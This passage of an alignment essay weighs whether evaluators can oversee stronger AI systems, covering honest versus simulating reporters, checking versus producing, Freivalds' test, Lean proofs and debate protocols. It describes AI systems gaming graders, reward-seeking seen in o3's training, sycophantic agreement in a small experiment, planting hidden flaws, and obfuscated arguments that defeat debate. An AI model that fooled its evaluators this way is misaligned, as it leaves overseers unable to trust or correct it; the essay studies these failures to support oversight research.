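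Contrastive finetuning is another option, since new beliefs about the evaluator should change only the simulator's answers.

Finally, training might favour honest solutions without anyone arranging it.

### Which solution training favours

The main reason for hope is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. A direct translator might be simpler than a human simulator, because it needs only to find where the predictor represents the answer, not a whole model of how people reason about the world. Training might therefore find the direct translator first.

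Some experiments support this. Harris and colleagues discuss work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models avoided some, but not all, of their teachers' mistakes. They did so more reliably after extra training on unlabelled material related to the task. This suggests that a model learns the intended concept more easily when it already represents that concept clearly. The results are encouraging because copying the teachers' mistakes would have scored better than answering correctly.

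*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a different argument for optimism. It proposes that a language model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them. When researchers trained a model to put security holes in code without being asked, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Explicitly requesting insecure code in the training prompts, a method called inoculation prompting, prevented this, presumably because the same answers no longer suggested a malicious character. By the same reasoning, training on thousands of correct answers might select an honest expert. But those answers also fit a character who tells judges what they want to hear, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely persona selection explains what AI assistants do.

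Some pessimists argue that training will probably find a bad solution simply because bad solutions far outnumber good ones. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) replies that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to memorise their training data and fail on everything else, which they rarely do. This is a good reply to the counting argument, but it doesn't show which solution training tends to find.

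The argument from simplicity has a more serious problem. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters and found that this could favour the human simulator. Its size depends only on how complicated human reasoning is, but a direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's, which becomes harder as the predictor represents the world less like we do. If the predictor represented a room as atoms or fields, even counting the people in it could require a complicated translation. Simplicity might therefore favour honesty in today's models and the human simulator in much more capable ones, so success in weak-to-strong experiments may not carry over to those models.

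They find a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator must infer from the video what a human would conclude. They could not rule out that some set of training questions is hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage, though the simulator might still be faster on easier questions.

Other researchers think simplicity causes some of the failures that optimists hope it will prevent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites it as a leading explanation of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that a general drive to get a high score may take fewer parameters to represent than a separate motive for every kind of task.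 But it also suggests that developers can make the intended motives more likely by describing them prominently in a model's training data.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026) also proves that two standard ways of training on people's preferences make a system give some weight to irrelevant features that correlate with real value in training. This happens even with unlimited data and no wrong labels, though the proof assumes that training changes these weights only slightly. What a judge will believe is such a feature, because in training it always matches the truth.

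The same researchers reduced the problem by adding pairs of equally good answers with random labels, so that irrelevant differences between the answers did not predict the label. To apply this to honesty, developers would need pairs of equally true answers, only one of which the judge would accept. A judge who makes no mistakes in training provides no such pairs, so the developers would have to know something the judge does not.

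More reinforcement learning may also favor reasoning about reward. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL* (2026), training on more varied tasks makes this reasoning more likely to be selected, and with enough variety it can be selected even if its starting probability is very low. Højmark and colleagues saw reward-seeking increase during o3's training, and they expect it to keep growing as developers use more reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their situation. But real graders make mistakes, so the o3 result doesn't show what training would do if honesty and simulation scored the same.

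The outcome may depend partly on how the model behaves before reinforcement learning. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) illustrates how strategies that a model already tends to try can gain an early lead and keep it. If real training works this way, a model that starts out mostly honest might stay honest, and the developers' earlier choices would matter more than the scores.

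Chance may also affect which behavior a model learns. Harris and colleagues trained a small model to check simple sums for a user and rewarded it for agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. The size of this reward varied and was stated in a label in each task. After training, they gave the model a new label, for an evaluator that gave no credit for mistaken agreement. Of nine runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, six adapted well to the strict evaluator and three kept agreeing. On average, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Training did not reward the two behaviors equally, however, since always agreeing would have earned somewhat less.

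The method tries to use evaluator modelling rather than prevent it. If a system has learned to give whatever answer the described evaluator would accept, developers can describe an evaluator who knows everything, and the system would then have to tell the truth. But the system might instead give the answers that people imagine such an evaluator would accept. Tests on one-digit sums can't distinguish these possibilities, because people already know the right answers.

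## Whether checking is easier than producing

A system that simulates its evaluator does no harm if the evaluator is right about every question that comes up. That is a demanding standard for an evaluator less capable than the system, but people often judge work they could not have done themselves. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute. If most tasks are like this, a weak evaluator could keep pace with a much stronger optimizer.

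Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) relies on this principle. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI, which planned to have AI systems do most of that research and people evaluate it. He points out that football spectators can tell who is winning, buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers can judge work in a fraction of the time it takes to do. His most precise example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews together take about 12, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

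That figure is less impressive than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on about 62% of them. Two committees can also agree because both missed the same flaw.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report about the diamond in the vault, defends the principle that checking is easier than producing with similar everyday cases. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

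### When a task is easy to check

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, also gives examples where checking takes as long as producing, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, since the checker has to read every digit. Checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

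Preparation can make checking easier, because the designers do the hard part once, in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of test cases makes a programming exercise similarly easy to check.

Wei lists five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
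3. The evaluator can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. The evaluator can rank solutions by how good they are, rather than only pass or fail them.

From these he derives a "verifier's law", which predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

These are conditions for training to work well, but they don't make an evaluator hard to game. Speed and scale let a training process try millions of solutions, which helps it find the evaluator's errors as well as real solutions. Only the fourth property concerns errors, and a check can track quality closely on ordinary solutions while failing on the rare ones that an optimizer would search for. One of Wei's own examples has this problem. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, but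 a layperson can see only that the photos load, not whether the site stores passwords safely.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people who find checking easy have generalised from a biased sample.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the question of whether a sudoku grid has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Leike cites this belief in support of his principle.

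Wentworth replies that NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, but that doesn't show how many of the tasks people care about are also easier to check than to do. He suspects that everyday examples have the same bias, because people mostly buy, sell and delegate things whose quality they can see. Leike's example of sports fits this suspicion, since Leike himself argues that a sport would not be worth watching if the audience couldn't tell who was ahead.

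In Wentworth's counterexample, it is easier to write a computer program that halts, or eventually stops, than to check whether a given program halts. A single line that prints a word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

Cryptography depends on tasks whose outputs are easier to produce than to check. Leike acknowledges that it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

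Wentworth thinks that checking becomes hard mainly when there is an adversary. Someone writing a program can stick to methods they understand, but a checker has to handle any program they are given.

### Sending the work back

Christiano answers that a judge doesn't have to accept what it can't check. Suppose a customer asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The customer can send it back and ask for something simpler. Similarly, someone who ordered a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller one if they can't tell whether the pile is tall enough.

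The judge also needs to decide only the case at hand. Turing's theorem rules out a method for deciding whether any given program halts, but anyone can see that some one-line programs halt. The programmer could even supply a proof that the program halts, so that the judge only has to check the proof.

These answers handle the halting example, since a customer who wants a program that halts can get one. But a judge that accepts only programs without loops will never pass one that runs forever, and will also reject almost all useful software. In the terms used for interactive proofs, this judge is sound but far from complete. How much that matters depends on whether good work exists in a form the judge can check.

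A judge that rejects whatever it can't check is protected only if it notices when it can't check something. Consider a program that starts with x = 0, keeps adding 0.1, and stops when x is exactly 1. On most computers it runs forever, because the usual binary format can't store 0.1 exactly, and after ten steps x is 0.9999999999999999. A reviewer who didn't know this would expect the program to stop after ten steps and approve it without any doubt.

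Christiano expects that someone could usually point out such a mistake, and that the reviewer would then recognise it. Here, printing x at each step would be enough. He also looked at some results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replies that an attack too subtle for people to recognise would also be missing from anyone's collection of examples, so the lack of such examples is very weak evidence. Christiano suggests looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and using software as a test case, because someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. That would be much better evidence than either man's impressions, but it requires someone who can find the flaw.

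Part of their disagreement is about how good an evaluator has to be. Wentworth says reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers needn't catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to do it if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work. Christiano accepts something like the best-response standard, under which gaming brings no advantage, while Wentworth has in mind cases where a single undetected error is a disaster.

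Even if checking is easier than producing, a system that models its evaluator may find it easier to fool the evaluator than to do the work. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a related proposal to hand alignment research to AI, one critic objects that rewarding whatever looks promising to a reviewer also rewards whatever fools the reviewer. Suppose an honest solution takes 100 hours, a check takes one hour, and a fake that passes the check takes ten hours. Checking is then a hundred times faster than producing, but faking is still the fastest way to get a high score.

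### Choosing a refrigerator

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that hidden flaws are normal, using his keyboard, carpet, chair and refrigerator as examples. If he researched any of them closely, he writes, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, they don't take them into account when choosing what to buy, and manufacturers have no reason to remove them. He expects alignment research by AI systems to go wrong in the same way.

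He adds that choosing the best refrigerator is outside NP, because he couldn't write down a test for which one best serves his own long-term values. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best wouldn't help him, since he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. One reader of the essay points out that this makes the choice different in kind from a hard computation. More computing power wouldn't help, because nobody has defined a computation to carry out.

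Suppose a cheap door seal saves the manufacturer £10 but costs the owner £80 in wasted electricity over the years. Buyers compare price, size and noise, so the appliance with the cheap seal sells better.

Judging only the refrigerator at hand doesn't help the buyer, since it has the bad seal. Refusing to buy what can't be checked helps more. Buyers could insist on a published energy test, which would expose the seal. But they also can't inspect the compressor, wiring or coolant, and a buyer who refused every hidden part would have to go without a refrigerator.

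Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objects that Wentworth argues against the claim that checking is easy, when Christiano claims only that checking is easier than producing. For Shah, the flaws in a refrigerator count against Christiano's claim only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them, and it plainly wouldn't be. Other readers make the same point with pepper grinders and water bottles, which anyone can test but few people can make.

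Shah is right about the comparison, and it explains why people are better off buying refrigerators than building them. But manufacturers can still profit from using a cheap seal. In training, that incentive matters more than whether the designers could have done the work themselves, because training strengthens whatever scores well. In a similar example from Leike's essay, buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in them, and low-quality products often flood the market.

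An owner can live with losing £80, but Wentworth worries more that a single property that people need in order to survive, and can't check, is enough to make delegating alignment research fail. His possible examples include whether a system is strategically deceiving people and whether it is building another AI. A critic replied that people can check for some forms of deception, and that developers could learn from catching those how prone their training was to producing deception. This seems reasonable as long as developers treat what they catch as a warning about their methods. If they only train the system to stop the deception they catch, they may be left with the kinds they can't detect, as happened with the weaker lie detectors in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

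### A check that works even when the optimizer knows it

For some tasks, an evaluator can do much less work than the optimizer and still be almost impossible to fool. The standard example is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers.

Suppose the evaluator gives the optimizer two tables of whole numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and asks for their product AB. To get one entry, the optimizer multiplies a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adds up the results. That takes 1,000 multiplications for each of a million entries, or a billion in all. The optimizer returns a table C, and the evaluator wants to check whether C equals AB without repeating the whole calculation.

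The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut in the 1970s.

1. Draw a random vector r, a list of 1,000 numbers that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. Each step takes a million multiplications.
3. Multiply C by r, which takes another million.
4. Reject C if the two final lists differ.

If C is correct, A(Br) always equals Cr, so a correct answer always passes. If C is wrong, the table of differences D = AB − C has at least one entry that isn't zero. Call it d, and say it is in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

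d·rⱼ + (terms that don't depend on rⱼ).

Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, whatever the other terms add up to, so the total can't be zero for both values of rⱼ. Since the two values are equally likely, the test catches the wrong answer with probability at least 1/2.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the optimizer submits a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the evaluator finds that A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so it rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), and it misses the error. Two of the four vectors with entries 0 or 1 expose the error.

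The evaluator can reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer by testing it with more than one vector. With 20 independent vectors, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, just under one in a million. The 20 tests take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the ordinary method. The saving is proportionally larger for larger tables. With 10,000 rows and columns, the tests take 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

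The 20 tests together are therefore sound, with an error probability below one in a million. That limit holds for every wrong answer, including one chosen by a well-informed cheat, so soundness is a much stronger property than accuracy on typical answers. Suppose the evaluator instead recalculated 20 randomly chosen entries of C, which takes only 20,000 multiplications. If half the entries were wrong, this spot check would also miss the problem only about once in a million times. But an optimizer that knew the method could put a single wrong entry in C, and the spot check would then catch it only once in 50,000 times.

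Knowing how Freivalds' test works doesn't help the optimizer. Even if it has the evaluator's code and a complete proof of how the test works, any wrong table has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Two premises behind Cotra's argument fail here, because no class of wrong answers reliably passes and the optimizer can't predict which attempts will pass.

The evaluator can announce its rule in advance, but it has to draw the random vectors after the optimizer has submitted C. If it used the same 20 vectors every time and the optimizer learned them, cheating would be easy. An error confined to one row of C has 1,000 adjustable numbers and has to satisfy only 20 linear equations to go unnoticed, so there are always errors that pass.

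The designers must also allow for the number of attempts. An optimizer that submitted a million wrong tables could have up to a 61% chance of getting at least one accepted. Doubling the number of vectors to 40 takes little extra computation and reduces the chance of accepting any given wrong table to below one in a trillion.

Freivalds' test checks only whether C equals A times B, so the designers have to make sure themselves that A and B were the tables they needed.

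### What Lean checked in 722 manuscripts

The same division between the calculation and the request appears in computer-checked mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write a theorem and its proof, and a computer checks every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

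OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for mathematics at this level. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the files released with the manuscripts included a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

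This pattern is weak evidence for trusting the Lean proofs. A single error caused all three withdrawals, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would probably have fallen outside Lean's coverage. The better reason to trust the proofs is that Lean rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before it, including a step with the wrong sign.

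But Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, and somebody still has to check that the statement matches the manuscript's claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by a mathematician who works with Lean, shows how easily the two can differ. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

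In that example, people would soon notice the mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of it.

Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. This was not gaming, since OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem and probably published while some of the Lean versions were still incomplete. But a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have thought the computer had checked more than it had.

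Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the original theorem easily. In some fields, though, the statement depends on many definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's standard library, which human experts check carefully. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. In November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully.

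He writes that the best evidence for the correctness of Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the classification false, and then no proof would exist. This is a good argument about accidental mistakes, but it works less well for a system that chooses the definitions and is rewarded for finishing, because it could look for definitions that make the theorem easier to prove.

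Even running the check can take effort. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it on his own machine. Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Leike raises the same concern about evaluating code in general. If a program is too dangerous to run before it has been reviewed, finding a hidden flaw by reading could take longer than writing the program again.

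In August 2026, Lean's lead developer described a soundness bug in the part of Lean that checks proofs. A bug of this kind could make Lean accept a false theorem, so an optimizer that modelled Lean would have reason to look for another. Still, unlike a human rater's limited knowledge, a bug in a checking program can be found and permanently fixed.

### Where the reply works

Checking can be enough to control a stronger optimizer when the designers can state exactly what they want, a sound test for it exists, and the optimizer can do good work in a form that the test accepts. Matrix products meet all three conditions. So do proofs of theorems that people have already stated in Lean, barring bugs in Lean. If the system writes the statement as well as the proof, it can prove a different theorem from the one people wanted.

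Software meets these conditions only in part. Wentworth argues that writing down formally what a program should do is often at least as much work as writing the program, and a programmer who forgets about customers who joined on 29 February can also forget them in the formal description. The description is short for some programs, such as a sorting program, which has to return the same items in the right order. But a reviewer of a billing system can check many requirements and still not know whether the list is complete.

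Working out what to check can take more effort than producing the thing to be checked. Christiano thinks recognising a good cipher is obviously easier than designing one, but before anyone could recognise one, cryptographers had to spend decades discovering the kinds of attack it must withstand. A critic of his view guesses that designing AES, the most widely used modern cipher, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as discovering those attacks. Nobody has proved AES secure, so the check is still incomplete.

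A central point of *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is that some parts of alignment research, the task Leike most wanted to delegate, seem easier to evaluate than others. If an AI system proposes a way of training models to lie less, people can rerun the experiment and count the lies. If it argues that the method will still work on models much more capable than any that exist, people can't run an experiment and have to judge the argument.

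Leike recognises that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. He expects any measure of research quality to fail eventually if a system optimizes hard enough for it, but he thinks such a measure could stay useful long enough to produce better methods. That depends on how soon systems learn to write flawed research that looks good, which can't be predicted from how easy honest research is to check. When an argument is too long or difficult for a judge to check alone, the main proposal is to have a second AI system look for flaws.

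## Debate, and the problem of flaws nobody can find

In a debate, one AI system defends an argument and another attacks it, so the judge decides only the point on which they end up disagreeing and doesn't have to search a long argument for flaws. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and then a person picks the winner. Debate is a serious reply to Cotra, whose main argument leaves it out, because the opponent can be a copy of the system it attacks. The part of the evaluator that looks for the optimizer's mistakes then becomes more capable as the optimizer does.

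"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The person prefers Bali until the first system points out that their passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and skips others, such as the beaches and the weather. If both sides always pick their strongest point, the outcome of that line is evidence about how the others would have ended. Similarly, a novice who can't judge a single move in Go can tell which of two experts is better by watching them play and counting the score.

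All of this depends on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim.

### Halving a long argument

Their theorem replaces the person with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which is what "quickly" means in the definitions of P and NP. On its own, such a judge can settle the problems in P. If one system gives it certificates, it can settle those in NP. If two opposed systems debate optimally, over a number of turns that may also grow polynomially, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns.

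A short debate can cover a long calculation by repeatedly halving it. Suppose one system, the prover, claims that a calculation of 1,048,576 steps ends in a particular result.

1. The prover states the intermediate result after 524,288 steps.
2. The opponent picks the half that it says contains a mistake.
3. The prover states the result halfway through that half, the opponent picks again, and so on.

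Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, one step remains after 20 rounds, and the judge checks only that step.

A smaller case shows why a liar gets caught. Doubling 3 eight times gives 768, but the prover claims 770. The prover says the result after four steps is 48, which is right, so the opponent picks the second half. The prover then gives 192 after six steps and 384 after seven, both right, so the opponent picks the last step, and the judge sees that twice 384 isn't 770. The prover could have lied about an intermediate result instead, but that would only have moved the mistake to an earlier step. If the prover had told the truth, the opponent would have had no false step to find.

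*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for every problem debate can settle, the number of queries the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. Doubling the size therefore adds a roughly constant number of queries.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two systems argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, by revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Debate needs some evidence that neither side can invent, and here the debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them.

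### When neither side can find the flaw

The theorem places no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the halving game, the opponent must know whether each intermediate result is right, but a real system may not be able to work that out.

In the clearest example, a quick test can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer, and the widely used RSA encryption relies on this.

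Suppose a prover claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes of similar length. It argues that no number from 2 up to the square root divides it. The prover splits this range in half, the opponent must choose the half that contains a factor, and they repeat this with the chosen half until one number is left. Both systems have run a primality test and know that the claim is false, but neither knows where the factor is. If the opponent guesses, its chance of being right ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. The debate lasts about 1,000 rounds, so it will almost certainly end on a number that doesn't divide the original one. The judge confirms this, and the prover wins.

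This is an obfuscated argument. The prover doesn't need to know where its own flaw is, only that the opponent can't find it.

A judge who had heard of the Miller–Rabin test could dismiss this argument. In a less familiar field, the judge would see a long argument and an opponent who insists that it must be wrong somewhere but can't say where. If the judge accepts that objection, a dishonest opponent can use it to defeat any long, correct argument. If the judge rejects it, obfuscated arguments win. Debates between people about physics problems ran into this difficulty, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues think training could easily lead to obfuscation in some settings (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2026).

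A prover that models its opponent can exploit this problem by splitting a claim so that the flaw falls where the opponent can't locate it. Freivalds' test catches a wrong table with the same minimum probability wherever the error is, but an opponent who has to guess where the flaw is works more like a spot check, which usually misses a single well-hidden error. Making both systems more capable may not help, because composing such an argument can take little computation while finding its flaw remains infeasible. Adding an opponent would then be another improvement that leaves a class of false answers to exploit, as Cotra's argument requires.

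### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate protocol that avoids obfuscation by making the prover write out its entire argument, in steps that a person could judge, before the opponent replies. The opponent names one step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest side can always win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

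The prover with the 617-digit number can't use its trick here, because to write out its argument it would have to list every possible divisor, and there are far too many. If it could write the list, the opponent could read through it and find the false entry.

The motivating example for doubly-efficient debate is a long legal contract drafted by an AI system. One misplaced comma can cost millions, so somebody has to be sure of every passage, but no expert can read the whole contract each time the system produces one in training. With this kind of debate, a human rater would read only a few sentences.

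Human judgement also varies from person to person, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. It has to predict what share of raters would agree that the study is flawed. If it predicts three quarters and the opponent objects, the judge asks raters about that one study and compares their answers with the prediction.

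The number of ratings grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly small shifts in raters' opinions can change the final conclusion, so the method works best when no single judgement matters much. The number can be large even if it stays constant. With K equal to 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The authors' computer-checked version uses other constants, and a practical version could probably use far fewer ratings, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that human oversight would take little work.

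The main drawback is that the argument has to be written out in full. The halving game was appealing because it avoided this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation can be short when written for an AI system but impossibly long when every step must be simple enough for a person. For a software change, the coding system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

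### Estimating instead of refuting

Prover-estimator debate is designed to keep debates as short as in the halving game without letting a debater win by obfuscation. The opponent, now called the estimator, has an easier job than finding the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

Before the debate, the designers fix the number of levels d and a number ρ, explained below, that describes how fragile the prover's arguments may be.

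1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim under discussion into q subclaims.
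3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, which determines whether the larger claim counts as true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference goes the other way. The stakes are the size of the difference times 1/ρ^k, where k is the number of levels left.
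5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. At the bottom, a person answers the last question directly. The prover gains or loses by the same rule, now at full weight.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

In a small version of the prime-number debate, each claim splits into four subclaims, and three levels of splitting produce 64 statements at the bottom. The main claim is true only if all 64 are true, and ρ is 4. The prover claims that a composite number has no factors, but exactly one of the 64 statements covers a range that contains a factor.

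The estimator runs the primality test and gives the claim a probability of 0. When the prover splits the range into four, the estimator gives each quarter a 1/4 chance of containing the factor. In every combination it allows, exactly one of the four statements is false, so its new probabilities agree with the old one and the prover gains nothing. Each part has a 1/16 chance of containing the factor at the next level and a 1/64 chance at the bottom. The prover's best hope is to say that the estimator's 63/64 for the last statement is too low. If it can't locate the factor any better than by chance, it will gain 1/64 in 63 debates out of 64 and lose 63/64 in the other, so its average gain is zero. An honest prover who admitted that the number was composite would have earned 1/256.

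With q subclaims instead of four, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being the false one, and the same calculation applies. The prover knows it has hidden a flaw, but that doesn't help it unless it also knows where the flaw is.

A dishonest estimator loses if it uses the same trick against a true claim. Suppose the number is prime, but the estimator gives the claim a probability of 0 and spreads its doubt evenly. All 64 statements at the bottom are now true, so the prover gains 1/64 in every debate, four times what it would gain against an honest estimator. A judge who watched a single debate would usually see a true statement that the estimator slightly doubted in both cases, and could tell which side was lying only from the average payoff over many debates.

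### What the theorem promises

An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρδ of being wrong. If the conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, ρ is q, because small doubts about each one can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Other arguments are sturdier and have a lower ρ. If 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works, an estimator would have to doubt 2 of the 8 to undo the majority. Spread evenly over the 8, that doubt gives each a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4 even though there are 12 subclaims.

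This definition is new in the July 2026 version. An earlier version defined stability by conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error. The corrected definition limits each subclaim's own chance of being wrong and lets the errors depend on each other in any way.

Provability is the other requirement. An honest prover must be able to answer the question and every subclaim that could come up, so it can't rely on parts it doesn't understand.

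- Completeness: if an argument is both stable and provable, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has.
- Soundness: for every strategy the prover might use, some estimator of limited size holds the prover's average payoff to at most its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η.

Soundness requires neither stability nor provability. If a prover can support a true answer only with a fragile argument, the protocol rejects that answer along with the false ones. It still doesn't reward false answers, which would be a worse failure for an evaluator than losing some true ones.

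The proof depends on fixing the prover's strategy first and then building an estimator against it, so the prover is the leader. A fixed improvement to the evaluator reverses this order, because the optimizer can model the improvement before choosing its strategy.

The small example shows why the estimator must be built after the prover. Suppose the estimator always spreads its doubt evenly, and the prover knows this. The prover plants a flaw whose location it knows, then steers every debate to one of the 63 true statements and claims that the estimator's probability is too low. It earns 1/64 by lying, four times the reward for honesty. An estimator built afterwards would detect that this prover always avoids one part of the argument and would stop doubting the others. Spreading doubt evenly is therefore right only against a prover that can't tell the parts apart.

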